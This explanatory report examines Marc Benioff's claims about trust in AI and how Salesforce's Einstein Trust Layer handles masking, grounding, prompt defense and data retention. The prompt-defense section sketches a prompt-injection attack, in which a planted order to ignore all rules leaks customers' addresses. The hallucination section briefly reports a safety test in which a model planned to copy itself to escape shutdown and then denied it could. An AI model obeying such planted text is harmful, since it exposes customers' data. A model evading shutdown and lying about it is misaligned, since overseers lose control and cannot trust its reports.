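# Marc Benioff on trust in AI and Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer

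## What does Benioff mean when he calls trust Salesforce's highest value?

Marc Benioff is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Salesforce, a San Francisco company that sells business software by subscription over the internet. He started it in 1999 with Parker Harris, Dave Moellenhoff and Frank Dominguez, who were partners in a software consultancy. Salesforce took in about $41.5 billion in its 2026 financial year. Its core product is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's records of its customers, including contact details, deals under negotiation and complaints. These records belong to the companies that pay for the software, and Salesforce only keeps them, so it had reason to talk about trust long before it sold any AI.

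Since 2023 Benioff has made trust the centre of his case for generative AI. Following that case requires a few terms. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The prompt is everything that goes into the model, including the question, any instructions, and often company data that other software has added, such as a customer's order history. An LLM writes fluently whether or not it has the facts, and a false statement it presents as fact is called a hallucination. An agent is a system that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. It might look up an order and issue the refund, where a simpler assistant would draft an email about it. Agentforce, which Salesforce introduced in 2024, is its platform for building and running agents.

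Salesforce's *Our values guide every decision* puts trust first among five values, ahead of customer success, innovation, equality and sustainability. It describes trust as dedication to "security, availability, transparency, deep listening, and delivering on our commitments." An outsider can measure availability more easily than deep listening.

### Where the value came from

Benioff dates trust's place as Salesforce's highest value to the company's founding. In *Trailblazer* (2019), written with Monica Langley, he says the company adopted trust as its number one value "two decades earlier". Leaf (2019) printed the passage alongside an interview in *Salesforce founder Marc Benioff*. In a 2026 post about a *Newsweek* award, Salesforce also put trust "at the center of everything" from 1999.

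Trust was not among the values in Salesforce's first planning document. Since the company's first weeks, Benioff has run it with a document he calls a V2MOM, for vision, values, methods, obstacles and measures. He wrote the first one on an American Express envelope in April 1999, according to CRM magazine's *Salesforce.com's Secret Weapon*. He reproduced it in *Behind the Cloud* (2009), his book on the company's first decade. Dahunsi, a blogger who copied out the text, lists its values in order as world-class organization, time to market, functional, usability and value-added partnerships. *Write a V2MOM*, a lesson on Salesforce's training site, contrasts those values with the current ones, which include trust.

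By Benioff's 2009 account, trust still wasn't Salesforce's first value after ten years. He told Myron and Weinberger (2009), in *The Cloud Pleaser*, that he had just reviewed a decade of V2MOMs and that "the number-one value has always been customer success."

Salesforce seems to have added trust to its list of values because of a run of outages. On December 20, 2005, the service went down for nearly six hours, and on January 6 a smaller failure hit customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. eWeek's *Benioff Acknowledges Uptime Woes* (2006) quoted Benioff blaming "some type of quirky architecture," while some customers reported more trouble than the company had confirmed. In the chapter of *Behind the Cloud* that O'Reilly lists as *Play #56*, Benioff adds that a competitor signed up for a free trial to know when the site was down, then tipped off the press, and that journalists called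 within minutes.

Salesforce's executives concluded that silence had annoyed customers as much as the failures had. They put up a public page showing the system's daily status, including slowdowns. Bruce Francis, then the vice president of corporate strategy, told Fortt (2008), in *‘Cloud’ computing’s reliability gap*, that this openness "really helped build trust." Aaron Ross, who managed a sales team at the company, recalls in *Predictable Revenue* that "Customer Trust" was a top corporate value in a year of recurring technical problems. Ross gives no year, but 2006 fits because that year's vision statement, in the series that Dahunsi copied out, begins with delivering "trusted customer and partner success."

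The founding story still has some basis. In Salesforce's 25th anniversary feature, Harris recalls that people in 1999 hesitated to put their credit card numbers on the internet, "much less their customer lists." So winning trust was probably a sales problem from the start, then became a stated priority around 2006 and the fixed top value some time between 2009 and 2018. In 2006, trust had a fairly narrow meaning. Salesforce would keep the service running and admit when it was down, and customers could check that promise against a web page.

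### What the ranking is for

In *Create Strategic Company Alignment With a V2MOM*, first published in 2013, Benioff (2024) says he ranks his values because ranking forces him to choose between competing priorities: "if everything is a priority, nothing is." The training lesson illustrates the same point with Johnson & Johnson's response when someone tampered with bottles of Tylenol in 1982. The company pulled the drug from shelves, at a cost of $100 million, because the company put customer safety first.

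While writing *Trailblazer*, Benioff wanted to show the draft to 450 Salesforce executives. A colleague objected that a copy might leak and hurt sales. According to Salesforce's account of the editing, Benioff reminded the colleague that trust came first. Here he meant trust in his own staff rather than the reliability of Salesforce's service.

Benioff also treats the order of the values as flexible. He told Leaf that they "are all dancing together" and that different teams will want to prioritize them differently at different moments. His main argument for putting trust first is about business. "Trust has to be your highest value in your company," he said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018. "And if it's not, something bad is going to happen." His example there, according to IT Business' *Salesforce CEO calls for heightened regulation and leadership changes among tech giants*,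 was Uber, which in his view had chased growth until its culture went bad and users deleted the app. He told Leaf that employees, customers and investors all leave a company where trust isn't the highest value.

If that is right, trust and profit don't conflict for long, and ranking trust first rarely changes what Salesforce does. The ranking is tested only when trust costs money. The best candidate for such a test in Salesforce's history is its decision not to exploit the data it stores. Amy Weaver, the company's finance chief at the time of the anniversary feature, recalled in it that many competitors were using customer data for their own benefit, and that Salesforce wondered whether it was "leaving opportunities on the table." The company decided that the data belonged to the customer. Weaver thinks the choice has paid off, so it is hard to know how much Salesforce gave up.

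Benioff's claim also raises the question of whose trust counts. When he called trust "our highest value" in a September 2018 keynote, Fortune (2018) noted that Salesforce had drawn a public backlash over its own policies. One source of anger, which Benioff discusses in *Trailblazer*, was the US government's use of Salesforce software in its border operations while it was separating migrant children from their families. Security, availability and honesty about outages do not address that complaint. Benioff responded with an Office of Ethical and Humane Use, a team that examines how customers use the products.

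### Trust as the case for generative AI

Salesforce had sold predictive AI under the name Einstein since 2016. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, it announced Einstein GPT, its first generative AI product line. On June 12 it announced AI Cloud, a suite for generating sales emails, service replies, marketing copy and code. It also announced the first version of the Einstein Trust Layer, then called the Einstein GPT Trust Layer, a set of controls between Salesforce data and the language models. Salesforce (2023) priced a starter pack at $360,000 a year.

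The same release said that worries about generative AI were "creating a trust gap." Its evidence was a Salesforce survey in which 73% of employees believed the technology brought new security risks, and nearly 60% of those who planned to use it didn't know how to keep data secure. That is evidence of unease among possible buyers, and no measure of how often anything went wrong. At the launch Benioff named five problems with the leading models, which Axios' *Salesforce pitches a safer AI for business* recorded:

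- **Lack of privacy.** A prompt can contain personal or confidential details, and they travel to whoever runs the model.
- **Lack of control over data.** Once the details have left, the company that sent them may have no say in who keeps them or for what purpose.
- **Hallucinations.** The model states falsehoods as fact.
- **Bias.** Its answers may treat groups of people unfairly, following patterns in the text it learned from.
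- **Toxicity.** It may produce abusive or offensive text.

These problems need different remedies. Privacy and control depend on where data goes, and a vendor can make a definite promise about that in a contract. The other problems lie in what the model writes, and a vendor can make bad output rarer but can't give the same kind of promise that it won't occur. Because "trust" covers both, it is easy to mistake a promise about data for a promise about answers. The list also leaves out deliberate attacks, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read. That omission was tolerable while the product drafted emails for a person to check, but it became much less so once the product could act.

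Benioff gave the fullest version of the argument in September 2023 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. "The AI revolution is a trust revolution," he said in the keynote (Moore, *Salesforce CEO*, 2023). He called hallucinations lies, but he spent more time on data. CRN's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2023* (2023) printed long extracts, in which he argued roughly that companies that make language models are "just algorithm companies" whose models improve only with more data. In his account, they had already taken what they could from the internet ("mostly they stole it") and now wanted corporate data. Other technology vendors, especially those with consumer businesses, already made money from their users' data. He argued that Salesforce didn't, and so had no such motive: "Your data isn't our product."

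Benioff also worried about data reaching the wrong people inside a company. He said the head of a bank had told him that the bank was putting all its customer information into a language model. Benioff asked where the "sharing model" was, meaning the rules that stop one banker from seeing another banker's clients. A model that has taken in all the data has no obvious way to apply those rules, whereas Salesforce already stores them with the records. This seems a stronger point than his attack on model makers, because it doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions.

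The incentive argument is reasonable for Salesforce itself. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less to gain from mining its customers' records than one that earns it from advertising, and more to lose if they find out. But others owned most of the models in question. Benioff told the audience that a model ingests a query and "you'll never see your data again." Three months earlier, Salesforce had announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, meant to help keep data within Salesforce. So a model maker could agree to leave customers' data alone, and Salesforce's promise partly depended on such agreements.

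### Who gains from the message

Fast Company Middle East's *Marc Benioff makes a pitch for generative AI you can trust* observed that some technologists warn about AI out of moral conviction and some to placate regulators, while for Benioff the warning is "a heck of a marketing pitch." The more a bank or an insurer fears sending its records to a chatbot, the more it will pay for a product that sits between the two. Axios reported thinly veiled digs at OpenAI in the June presentation, and noted that Salesforce was also working with OpenAI to bring ChatGPT into Slack, its workplace messaging product. Amazon held a similar middle position with its Bedrock service, which offered customers a choice of its own and its partners' models.

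Salesforce also invested in companies that make language models. Its generative AI fund had already bought into Anthropic and Cohere when Salesforce doubled the fund from $250 million to $500 million, on the day it launched AI Cloud. The company therefore stood to profit both from the spread of the models and from anxiety about them. These investments are in tension with Benioff's charge that model makers had mostly stolen their training data. He did not name any companies or make an exception for those Salesforce had invested in, at least in the extracts that CRN published.

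Some people who liked the product doubted the "trusted" label early on. Denis Pombriant, a CRM analyst, wrote in CRM Buyer in mid-2023 that he was "still leery of using 'trusted' as a descriptor." The day before, he had called the word inaccurate and said that customers pay for precision, meaning getting the right product to the right customer at the right time. After hearing Benioff present the idea, he partly changed his mind. He now thought that precision would make trust possible, and that companies in finance or health care had good reason to want it, since careless use of people's data could lead to a class action. He also cited more than 210 Salesforce AI patents and 220 research papers as proof that this was more than a marketing programme. The patents and papers show that the company had done research, but not whether the safeguards work.

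The claim can be true even though it serves Salesforce's interests. A customer can reasonably prefer a supplier whose sales depend on keeping a promise, if the customer can find out when the supplier breaks it. In 2006 the status page made that possible. An equivalent for AI is harder to build, because a customer can't see from outside what a model provider retains, and a false answer doesn't show up as an outage.

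### September 2026

Benioff returned to the ranking of values three years later. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and AI safety dominated Dreamforce that September. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the keynote to discuss a new product, Claudeforce, but he and Benioff spent most of the time on the pace of AI development, according to Kelly (2026) in *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*.

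Benioff told Herrera (2026), in *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*, that AI companies should rank their values so that they know what takes precedence when priorities conflict. This is the V2MOM rule, applied to firms whose models Salesforce resells, some of which it partly owns. He also said companies should answer for harm under product liability law, as carmakers do when a vehicle malfunctions, which would add an outside penalty that the V2MOM never had. He declined to say whether governments should regulate them as well.

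The addition matters because Benioff also said in the same interview that "only [tech] companies know what's going on in their lab." If so, nobody outside can tell whether a company that ranks trust first acts on that ranking, and the first real test may be a lawsuit after the damage. Benioff was talking about the companies that make the models, but Salesforce has sold its own agents since 2024, and an agent that leaks a customer's records or issues the wrong refund is also a malfunctioning product.

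## Why does Benioff call language models liars, and what did he propose to do about it?

At Dreamforce in September 2023, Benioff said he liked to ask language models who Marc Benioff was, and that the answers described somebody else. "They call them hallucinations. I call them lies," he said, in extracts CRN printed. "These LLMs are very convincing liars."

He returned to the theme on February 28, 2024, on a call with investors about Salesforce's quarterly results. He said the models "could be considered very confident liars," according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. He thought this made them dangerous for companies, because the models had no information about a company's customers and their output was sometimes made up. Salesforce had just issued a weak sales forecast, and its shares had fallen 4.5% in after-hours trading. Robison (2024) reported in *Marc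 Benioff unleashed a 30-minute tirade about AI's problems and 'stolen' data* that Benioff spent nearly half an hour of the call on the AI industry's faults, and that the shares recovered during the call but slipped again later that evening.

A lie normally requires a speaker who believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. A hallucination requires neither, since the model only produces likely text. In an article on AI deception, Salesforce itself describes hallucination as "unintentional. More fiction than fraud." It reserves "deception" for cases where a model has the truth and misrepresents it. One example is a test by the AI safety group Apollo Research in which a model planned to copy itself to another server to avoid a shutdown, then told the researchers it couldn't do so. By that standard, a model that gets Benioff's biography wrong isn't lying.

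Calling the models liars is still a useful warning for business buyers. People expect software errors to be obvious, such as a blank field or a crash, but a hallucination reads as fluently and confidently as a correct answer, so the reader has no cue to doubt it.

But the word "liar" suggests the wrong remedy. Benioff himself said on the call that the models' makers had trained them on public data, which didn't include the company's records. The remedy for that is to give the models the missing information. Buyers would need a more honest supplier, which Benioff was offering, only if the problem were dishonesty. Salesforce also relied on many of the same models, and on the same call Benioff praised its partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, so any advantage had to come from what Salesforce put around them.

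### The Air Canada chatbot

Benioff's main example on the call was an airline he didn't name. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers couldn't claim the fare after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada wouldn't pay.

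In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) decided the dispute for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission." He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

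Benioff said the chatbot ran on "one of these big models" and had "hallucinated the option," and that the airline had to answer for "a digital employee" as it would for a human one. Later in the call, a speaker said the airline, a Salesforce customer, "did not use our technology" and had used "some kind of rogue AI that they picked off the internet." MarketBeat's transcript attributes this passage to Brian Millham, then the chief operating officer. Robison attributes it to Benioff, which fits better because the speaker mentions his own Twitter feed and the story he had told earlier in the call.

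Benioff's legal point is sound, though Rivers used a simpler argument to reach it. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or a static page.

The technical point is probably wrong. An Air Canada spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. Moffatt's conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the ruling by the law firm McMillan, raises the possibility that it chose pre-written replies by keyword. If so, no model invented the refund, and the software probably repeated an incorrect policy that someone had written.

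The industry analyst Rebecca Wetteman raised a similar possibility at the time. She didn't know whether the chatbot had made the rule up, and thought the case was also about "exposing bad data," according to *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Warns of More GenAI Chatbot Blunders* (Mitchell, 2024). That matters for Benioff's remedies because a system that relies on company data can repeat a company's mistakes.

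### From the send button to the agent

Benioff's first remedy was to keep a human in the loop. At the launch event in New York in June 2023, Alan Murray of *Fortune* asked him about ChatGPT's disregard for facts. "We're not going to solve this problem," Benioff replied, according to Gordon's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says we're not going to stop A.I. …*. He said that was why, at Salesforce, "there's always somebody involved before they push the send button."

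An employee who might know the customer would read each draft and could catch false statements. This promise did not depend on the model getting better, but it limited how much labour the product could save.

At Dreamforce three months later, he predicted a wave of autonomous agents. On the February 2024 call, he offered investors AI "without the hallucinations." He said this required a good interface, a capable model and, above all, deep access to the customer's data and to metadata, which describes what the data means. This approach relies on grounding, in which software adds relevant company records to a prompt so that the model bases its answer on them.

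In September 2024 Benioff promoted Agentforce as the successor to copilots, which help employees but leave the decisions to them. He compared Microsoft's Copilot to Clippy, the company's much-mocked office assistant of the 1990s. Agents would deal with customers directly, and he wanted a billion consumers using them within a year. He said in CRN's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2024* (2024) that they would be "some of the lowest hallucination agents you have ever experienced" because Salesforce already held the data, workflows and access rules that an agent needs. He sounded less certain with journalists and analysts at the same conference, calling the project "a very high-wire act" and predicting that some of it would "go horribly wrong."

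Ten months later, Benioff was again calling for human review, telling Kahn (2025) in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment* that "every AI needs its own fact checker, and those fact checkers are humans." He estimated that models were 50% or 60% accurate on their own and about 90% accurate with Salesforce's data. But by then Salesforce's agents had held more than a million conversations with customers, and Kahn reported that they successfully handled 85% of service inquiries. With that many conversations, people probably could not have approved each reply before it was sent.

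In 2023, "human in the loop" meant that a person read the message before the customer did. By 2025 it seems to have meant that people and agents shared the work, with employees handling about another million customer conversations over the same period. That arrangement may be sensible, but an employee who is talking to one customer doesn't protect another from an agent's wrong answer.

### Can company data replace the person?

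Salesforce makes a serious case that grounding prevents many of the errors a checker would otherwise have to catch. A model that answers a narrow question using the right document has far fewer gaps to fill than one that answers an open question from memory. Paul Battisson, who runs a company that makes Salesforce apps, supported this reasoning in Martin's *Are Agentforce Hallucinations a Problem (Or Is It Just Your Bad Data)?*, a set of interviews mostly from Dreamforce 2025.

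Shibani Ahuja, a Salesforce strategy executive, told Martin that when the company put an agent on its own help site, the answers were so inconsistent that staff thought it was hallucinating. They quickly shut it down and found that the site's help articles had contradicted one another for years without anyone noticing. Salesforce then used the agent to find the contradictions.

Brad Arkin, the chief trust officer, said his security team used Agentforce thousands of times a week to summarise tickets and build timelines. "To my knowledge, we never once had a single hallucination," he said. "To my knowledge" matters here because nobody notices a convincing hallucination. Battisson pointed out that a person will still read a ticket summary. Arkin's record therefore comes from the arrangement Benioff described in 2023, and it can't show that an agent is safe without a person reading its output.

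Sabastian Niles, Salesforce's chief legal officer, noted that employees, like AI agents, give wrong answers when they misread something or have incomplete information. That is fair, and a tired employee who approves a hundred drafts a day may not catch much. But a reviewer can stop a wrong answer after the model produces it, while grounding only changes what goes into the model. If Air Canada's chatbot had been grounded in the correct bereavement page, Moffatt would probably have received the right answer. But a chatbot grounded in a wrong article would have misled every customer who asked until somebody checked.

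Grounding can reduce a reviewer's work, and for some tasks it can make the reviewer unnecessary. Salesforce doesn't claim that grounding is enough by itself, and its *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* lists human oversight as part of its approach. *Less Hallucinations, More Trust* also reports that Agentforce resolved 70% of chats for 1-800Accountant, an accounting firm, during tax season without an appointment, case or call. Whether a company can do without the reviewer depends on how often the agent is wrong and how much harm each mistake does.

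### What the 93% figure measured

Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025) reported on June 26 on Benioff's interview with Emily Chang for *The Circuit*. According to The Stack, he said in the interview that Salesforce's agents were about 93% accurate. The next month, he told Kahn 90%.

Neither figure came with a definition. Morgan and Chittum, in *Marc Benioff Claims 93% AI Agent Accuracy*, noted that Benioff connected the 93% to Salesforce's work with its customers but did not make clear which agents or tasks he meant. For its help site, Salesforce had published how many people used the agent and what share of conversations it resolved, which was 84%. A resolution rate does not measure accuracy. Moffatt's chat would probably have counted as resolved, since the customer got a clear answer and then bought a ticket.

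Taken at face value, 93% accuracy means 70,000 faulty results per million. Morgan and Chittum compared this with Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million, and concluded that such an agent would suit routine questions but not credit limits or drug interactions. Six Sigma is a harsh standard for customer service, since human staff don't meet it either. A comparison with Salesforce's own support staff on the same questions would be more useful, but Benioff didn't offer one.

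### Fixed rules

In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said everyone had been more confident in the models a year earlier. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, her main reasons were the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

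Wallstreetcn's *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025) described several failures. Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that models given more than eight instructions began to leave some out. Vivint, a home security company with 2.5 million customers, had told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes the agent didn't. Another executive, Phil Mui, had described "drift," in which a customer asks an unrelated question and the agent loses track of its task, such as helping the customer fill in a form.

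None of these failures is a lie, or even a hallucination. The Vivint agent could skip the survey without stating anything false, and better customer records wouldn't have helped. Salesforce and Vivint fixed the problem with what they called deterministic triggers, which use ordinary software to send the survey each time, whatever the model does. Salesforce built the same idea into a tool called Agent Script, where the model still works out what the customer wants and handles the conversation, but fixed rules carry out the steps that must not vary.

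Salesforce denied that it had lost faith in language models. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) called the change "a step forward," on the grounds that models produce likely outcomes and a business can't approximate a medical policy. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the company had held from the start that a model alone wasn't sufficient. Benioff's earlier remarks partly support this. In 2024 he listed workflow and business process among Agentforce's advantages, but he offered them as reasons to expect accurate agents, with little hint that customers would need to move steps out of the model. Thattai also said that in finance or health care "90% consistency is not okay," though only months before, Benioff had said Salesforce's data could achieve about 90%.

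Fixed rules address the problem of skipped steps better than grounding does, and for a refund or a payment they can restore some of the certainty lost when the human checker was removed. But they don't check the sentences a model writes between those steps. They also carry out a wrong policy as reliably as a right one, which may be what happened at Air Canada.

By August 2026, however, Salesforce was praising at least one model. Salesforce (2026) announced Claudeforce, its partnership with Anthropic, as "The #1 AI Meets the #1 AI CRM." Anthropic's Claude supplies the reasoning, and Salesforce supplies the data, business logic and governance. The first product lets salespeople and agents update deal records from inside Claude.

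Benioff told Herrera that September that AI companies should face product liability, a proposal that also shifts the blame. In 2024 he had welcomed a ruling that made the business using the chatbot pay. Lawyers who spoke to National Magazine about that ruling thought Canadian law had not settled whether an AI developer owes any duty to a customer who never bought its product. Wetteman expected more companies to ask their vendors to share the risk by contract. A business without such a clause may have to pay for its agent's false answers itself.

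## How does the Einstein Trust Layer work, and what does it promise?

The Einstein Trust Layer combines software that processes each prompt sent to a language model and each reply with contracts that limit what the model's provider may do with the text. Salesforce launched it for features that draft text for an employee to check. It now also covers Agentforce, with one important control switched off. Salesforce calls it the Agentforce Trust Layer in some recent material.

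### One request, there and back

Suppose a man named Jim asks his credit card company in a chat why he can't upgrade his card. Jessica, the employee helping him, uses Service Replies, a Salesforce feature that suggests answers. (Jessica and the card problem come from Salesforce's *Follow the Prompt Journey*, a lesson on its training site.)

Service Replies starts from a template with instructions and blank fields. The software fills the fields from Jim's record, but it retrieves only what Jessica has permission to see, so the contents of records she can't open don't reach the model. This restriction is Salesforce's answer to the access problem in Benioff's 2023 story about the bank. The software also searches the company's help articles and adds a relevant passage, here one about minimum credit scores. Adding the record data and the passage is the grounding step.

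The layer then masks the prompt by searching it for personal details and replacing each one with a numbered placeholder. In Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, "Jim" becomes "Person_0". The model is then asked, in effect, to write to Person_0, a customer of five years who can't upgrade his card. It can usually do that well enough without the name. Meanwhile, the layer temporarily stores the link between Jim and his placeholder.

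The layer then adds standing instructions, which Salesforce calls prompt defense. One is not to answer anything the model has no data on, which should reduce hallucinations. Others are meant to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in data the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, an attacker could fill in a complaint form with an order to ignore all rules and list other customers' addresses. The model receives the company's instructions, including prompt defense, in the same stream of text as the attacker's, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Salesforce claims only that prompt defense makes a leak less likely, and the agents that dropped instructions in 2025 are a reason not to expect more.

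A gateway encrypts the prompt and sends it to the model, which belongs to OpenAI in Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey*, the second half of Jessica's story. When the reply comes back, the layer scores it for toxicity. Salesforce's *Inside the Einstein Trust Layer* (2023) describes the detector as a profanity filter combined with a small language model that Salesforce trained on 2.3 million prompts. At that point the scoring worked only in English and covered categories including hate, violence, sexual content, profanity and unsafe physical advice. The layer passes the score to the application that requested the reply. Developers have to read the score carefully, because 1 meant safest in the 2023 description but means most toxic in Jessica's lesson.

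None of these steps checks whether the reply is true. *Meet the Agentforce Trust Layer*, Salesforce's overview for customers, says toxicity detection scans text "for accuracy" as well as appropriateness, but none of the published categories concerns accuracy. A polite reply offering Jim a card he doesn't qualify for would pass.

Finally, the layer puts the real names back, and Jessica can send, edit or ignore the reply. Salesforce can record the exchange in an audit trail, with timestamps, the prompt, the model's original reply, the toxicity scores and what Jessica did with the draft.

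### What masking misses

Salesforce's 2025 blog post *LLM Data Masking* describes two kinds of masking. Pattern-based masking looks for text in a recognisable format, such as a Social Security number. Field-based masking masks the contents of any database field that the company using Salesforce has labelled as sensitive. Labels are probably more dependable than patterns where they exist. But a card number typed into the chat isn't in a labelled field, so the layer has to recognise it from the text.

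The layer can mask too much. Salesforce's masking lesson gives the example of a prompt asking for help downloading the Amazon app. The layer masks "Amazon" because it is a company name, so the model can't tell which app the customer wants. In another example, the layer mistakes a ten-digit order number for a US phone number and masks it, which can spoil a summary of the order. Even in Jessica's example, the layer replaces "Cumulus credit card" with a credit card placeholder, although the phrase contains no card number.

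Failing to mask a personal detail is worse for privacy than masking too much, and it is harder to notice, because the draft can look fine to Jessica even when the model has received a name it shouldn't have. Salesforce warns developers that no detection model can guarantee 100% accuracy, and that detection may be less accurate when a company works across several countries. It says its models were effective in internal tests but gives no figure. Even when Jim's name is masked, the model still receives the rest of his complaint, which could identify him if it is unusual enough.

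Masking also limits a prompt and its reply to a combined 65,536 tokens (words and word fragments), or roughly 50,000 English words. Some of the available models can handle much more. A company that wants a model to read a very long case history has to shorten the history or turn masking off.

### Who keeps the text

Zero data retention means a model provider commits by contract not to keep prompts or replies after processing them. Providers usually want to store them for a while to look for abuse. Under Salesforce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI stores nothing and Salesforce takes over moderation. In the 2023 version, OpenAI's systems could still check a request for abuse and alert Salesforce before discarding it.

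The zero-retention commitment binds the provider. Axios wrongly described it in June 2023 as zero retention "by Salesforce". Salesforce keeps the audit trail in its Data 360 platform. According to Salesforce's guide for administrators, a company must turn on the collection of this data, which then appears within 24 hours. The company can turn it off at any time, but this leaves a gap in its reports.

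Salesforce doesn't give a single retention period for customer data used with its agents. According to its *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025), Agentforce itself stores no customer data, and the retention rules depend on which Salesforce service holds the data. For the audit trail, Data 360's rules presumably apply.

Customers can verify only part of this. They can use the audit trail to see what was sent to the model and what came back, but not to confirm that OpenAI deleted its copy. Salesforce lists outside audits of Agentforce, including SOC 2 Type II, in which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. Salesforce also has data processing agreements with the providers that handle customer data. But customers still rely on a contract between Salesforce and the model provider for deletion of the provider's copy. In June 2025, a customer who wanted to know which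 outside model its agents used had to ask its Salesforce account executive.

The promise also has exceptions. If a company connects a model under its own contract with a provider, Salesforce still routes the requests through the Trust Layer, but that contract, not Salesforce's FAQ, governs what the provider keeps.

Zero retention also doesn't cover what Salesforce does with the records it already holds. In *Salesforce’s New AI Data Setting Sparks Debate Over What Customers Agreed To*, Semjonova reported in 2026 that customers could use a new setting to stop Salesforce from training "global predictive AI models" on their data. These models forecast or classify rather than write text. Sharing is on by default for most customers, and Salesforce keeps data it has already collected for up to 30 days after a customer opts out. In its 2025 FAQ, Salesforce said it didn't train generative models on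 customer data and would need customers to opt in first. A spokesperson told Semjonova that the new setting didn't affect zero retention by outside providers.

That is consistent with the contracts, and one customer told Semjonova he could trace the terms back to 2018. Paul Battisson, the app maker who defended grounding, pointed out that Salesforce was using the data to improve its products and wasn't selling it. Still, the practice is hard to reconcile with the impression Benioff gave in 2023, when he told customers that their data was not Salesforce's product. Some customers had thought the Trust Layer meant that Salesforce didn't use their data this way at all.

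### Why Salesforce turned masking off for agents

In 2024 Salesforce disabled masking for Agentforce. Salesforce explained in the 2025 post that masking added delay and interfered with the software that plans and carries out an agent's steps, and that many customers reported less accurate answers when it was on. The post gives the example of an agent that has to look up one account and list others like it. The agent needs the account's details to do this, and a placeholder gives it little to compare.

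This reasoning is credible. When masking hides an order number from Service Replies, Jessica gets a poor draft and throws it away. But an agent may need the number to find the order, and an error at that step can spoil every later step.

Masking continues for features outside Agentforce, such as Service Replies and summaries of record fields, and for prompt templates that customers run in Salesforce's own template builder. For agents, Salesforce named other protections:

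- **Zero retention agreements**, which it called "the first line of defense".
- **Guardrails and access controls**, which the customer sets to limit what an agent may do and which data it can reach.
- **Models inside the trust boundary**, meaning the systems that Salesforce itself controls. In the 2025 post this was still a plan, starting with Anthropic's Claude.

These measures don't replace masking. Access controls can keep an agent away from Jim's record, but if the agent needs the record, his name and other details now go to the model unmasked. Under the zero retention agreement, the provider promises not to keep them. With masking, the provider never received the details that the layer recognised, so protecting them didn't depend on the provider keeping its word. Salesforce gave up this protection in the product where a person is least likely to check a message before it goes out.

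Salesforce disclosed the change in its FAQ and lessons, and the current lessons still describe masking as disabled for agents. Other descriptions omit this exception. Salesforce's *The Enterprise AI Agent Era*, an undated post about trusting agents, lists "configurable data masking" among the safeguards for "every prompt". *Trust Layer*, a page in Salesforce's guide for Agentforce developers, also lists masking without an exception. Härtfelder, in *Salesforce*, a 2026 article for the German technology site heise, described the Trust Layer as removing personal data from an agent's prompt before it reaches an outside model, although masking was already off for agents. He also cautioned, fairly, that masking works only if the software recognises everything sensitive.

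The mistake also appears in security advice. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* recommends masking in the Trust Layer to reduce the danger from prompt injection in agents. The idea makes sense, since a model can't be tricked into revealing a number it never received. But an administrator who follows the advice for an Agentforce agent may believe that masking is working when it isn't.

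### Does the data ever leave Salesforce?

At the AI Cloud launch in June 2023, Benioff said that customers could use language models "without their data ever leaving Salesforce". Read literally, this was true only of models that Salesforce ran itself, not those of OpenAI, the first outside provider. In Jessica's lesson, the prompt is "ready to leave the Salesforce Trust Boundary" once the layer has prepared it. Salesforce says in its 2025 FAQ that in some cases it sends customer data directly to OpenAI.

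Salesforce's own technical description contains the same contradiction. Salesforce explained in 2023 that the gateway sends prompts to external models, then concluded that the gateway ensures "the data remains within Salesforce". The most charitable reading is that no copy *stays* outside. Encryption doesn't prevent the data from leaving, because it protects the prompt in transit and the provider's system has to decrypt it before the model can use it. With masking on, Benioff could at least have said that recognised personal details remained within Salesforce, but even that narrower claim stopped applying to agents in 2024.

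Salesforce came closer to what Benioff had promised when it brought in Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several companies. In October 2025, Salesforce (2025) described Anthropic as the first language model provider "fully integrated within the Salesforce trust boundary". It said all of Claude's traffic stayed in Salesforce's virtual private cloud, a section of Amazon's network reserved for Salesforce. The prompts go to Amazon, which hosts the model and has a data processing agreement with Salesforce, and not to Anthropic. So "inside Salesforce" means inside a space that Salesforce manages on Amazon's computers. Many companies already accept this for ordinary software, and it leaves one fewer company handling the data.

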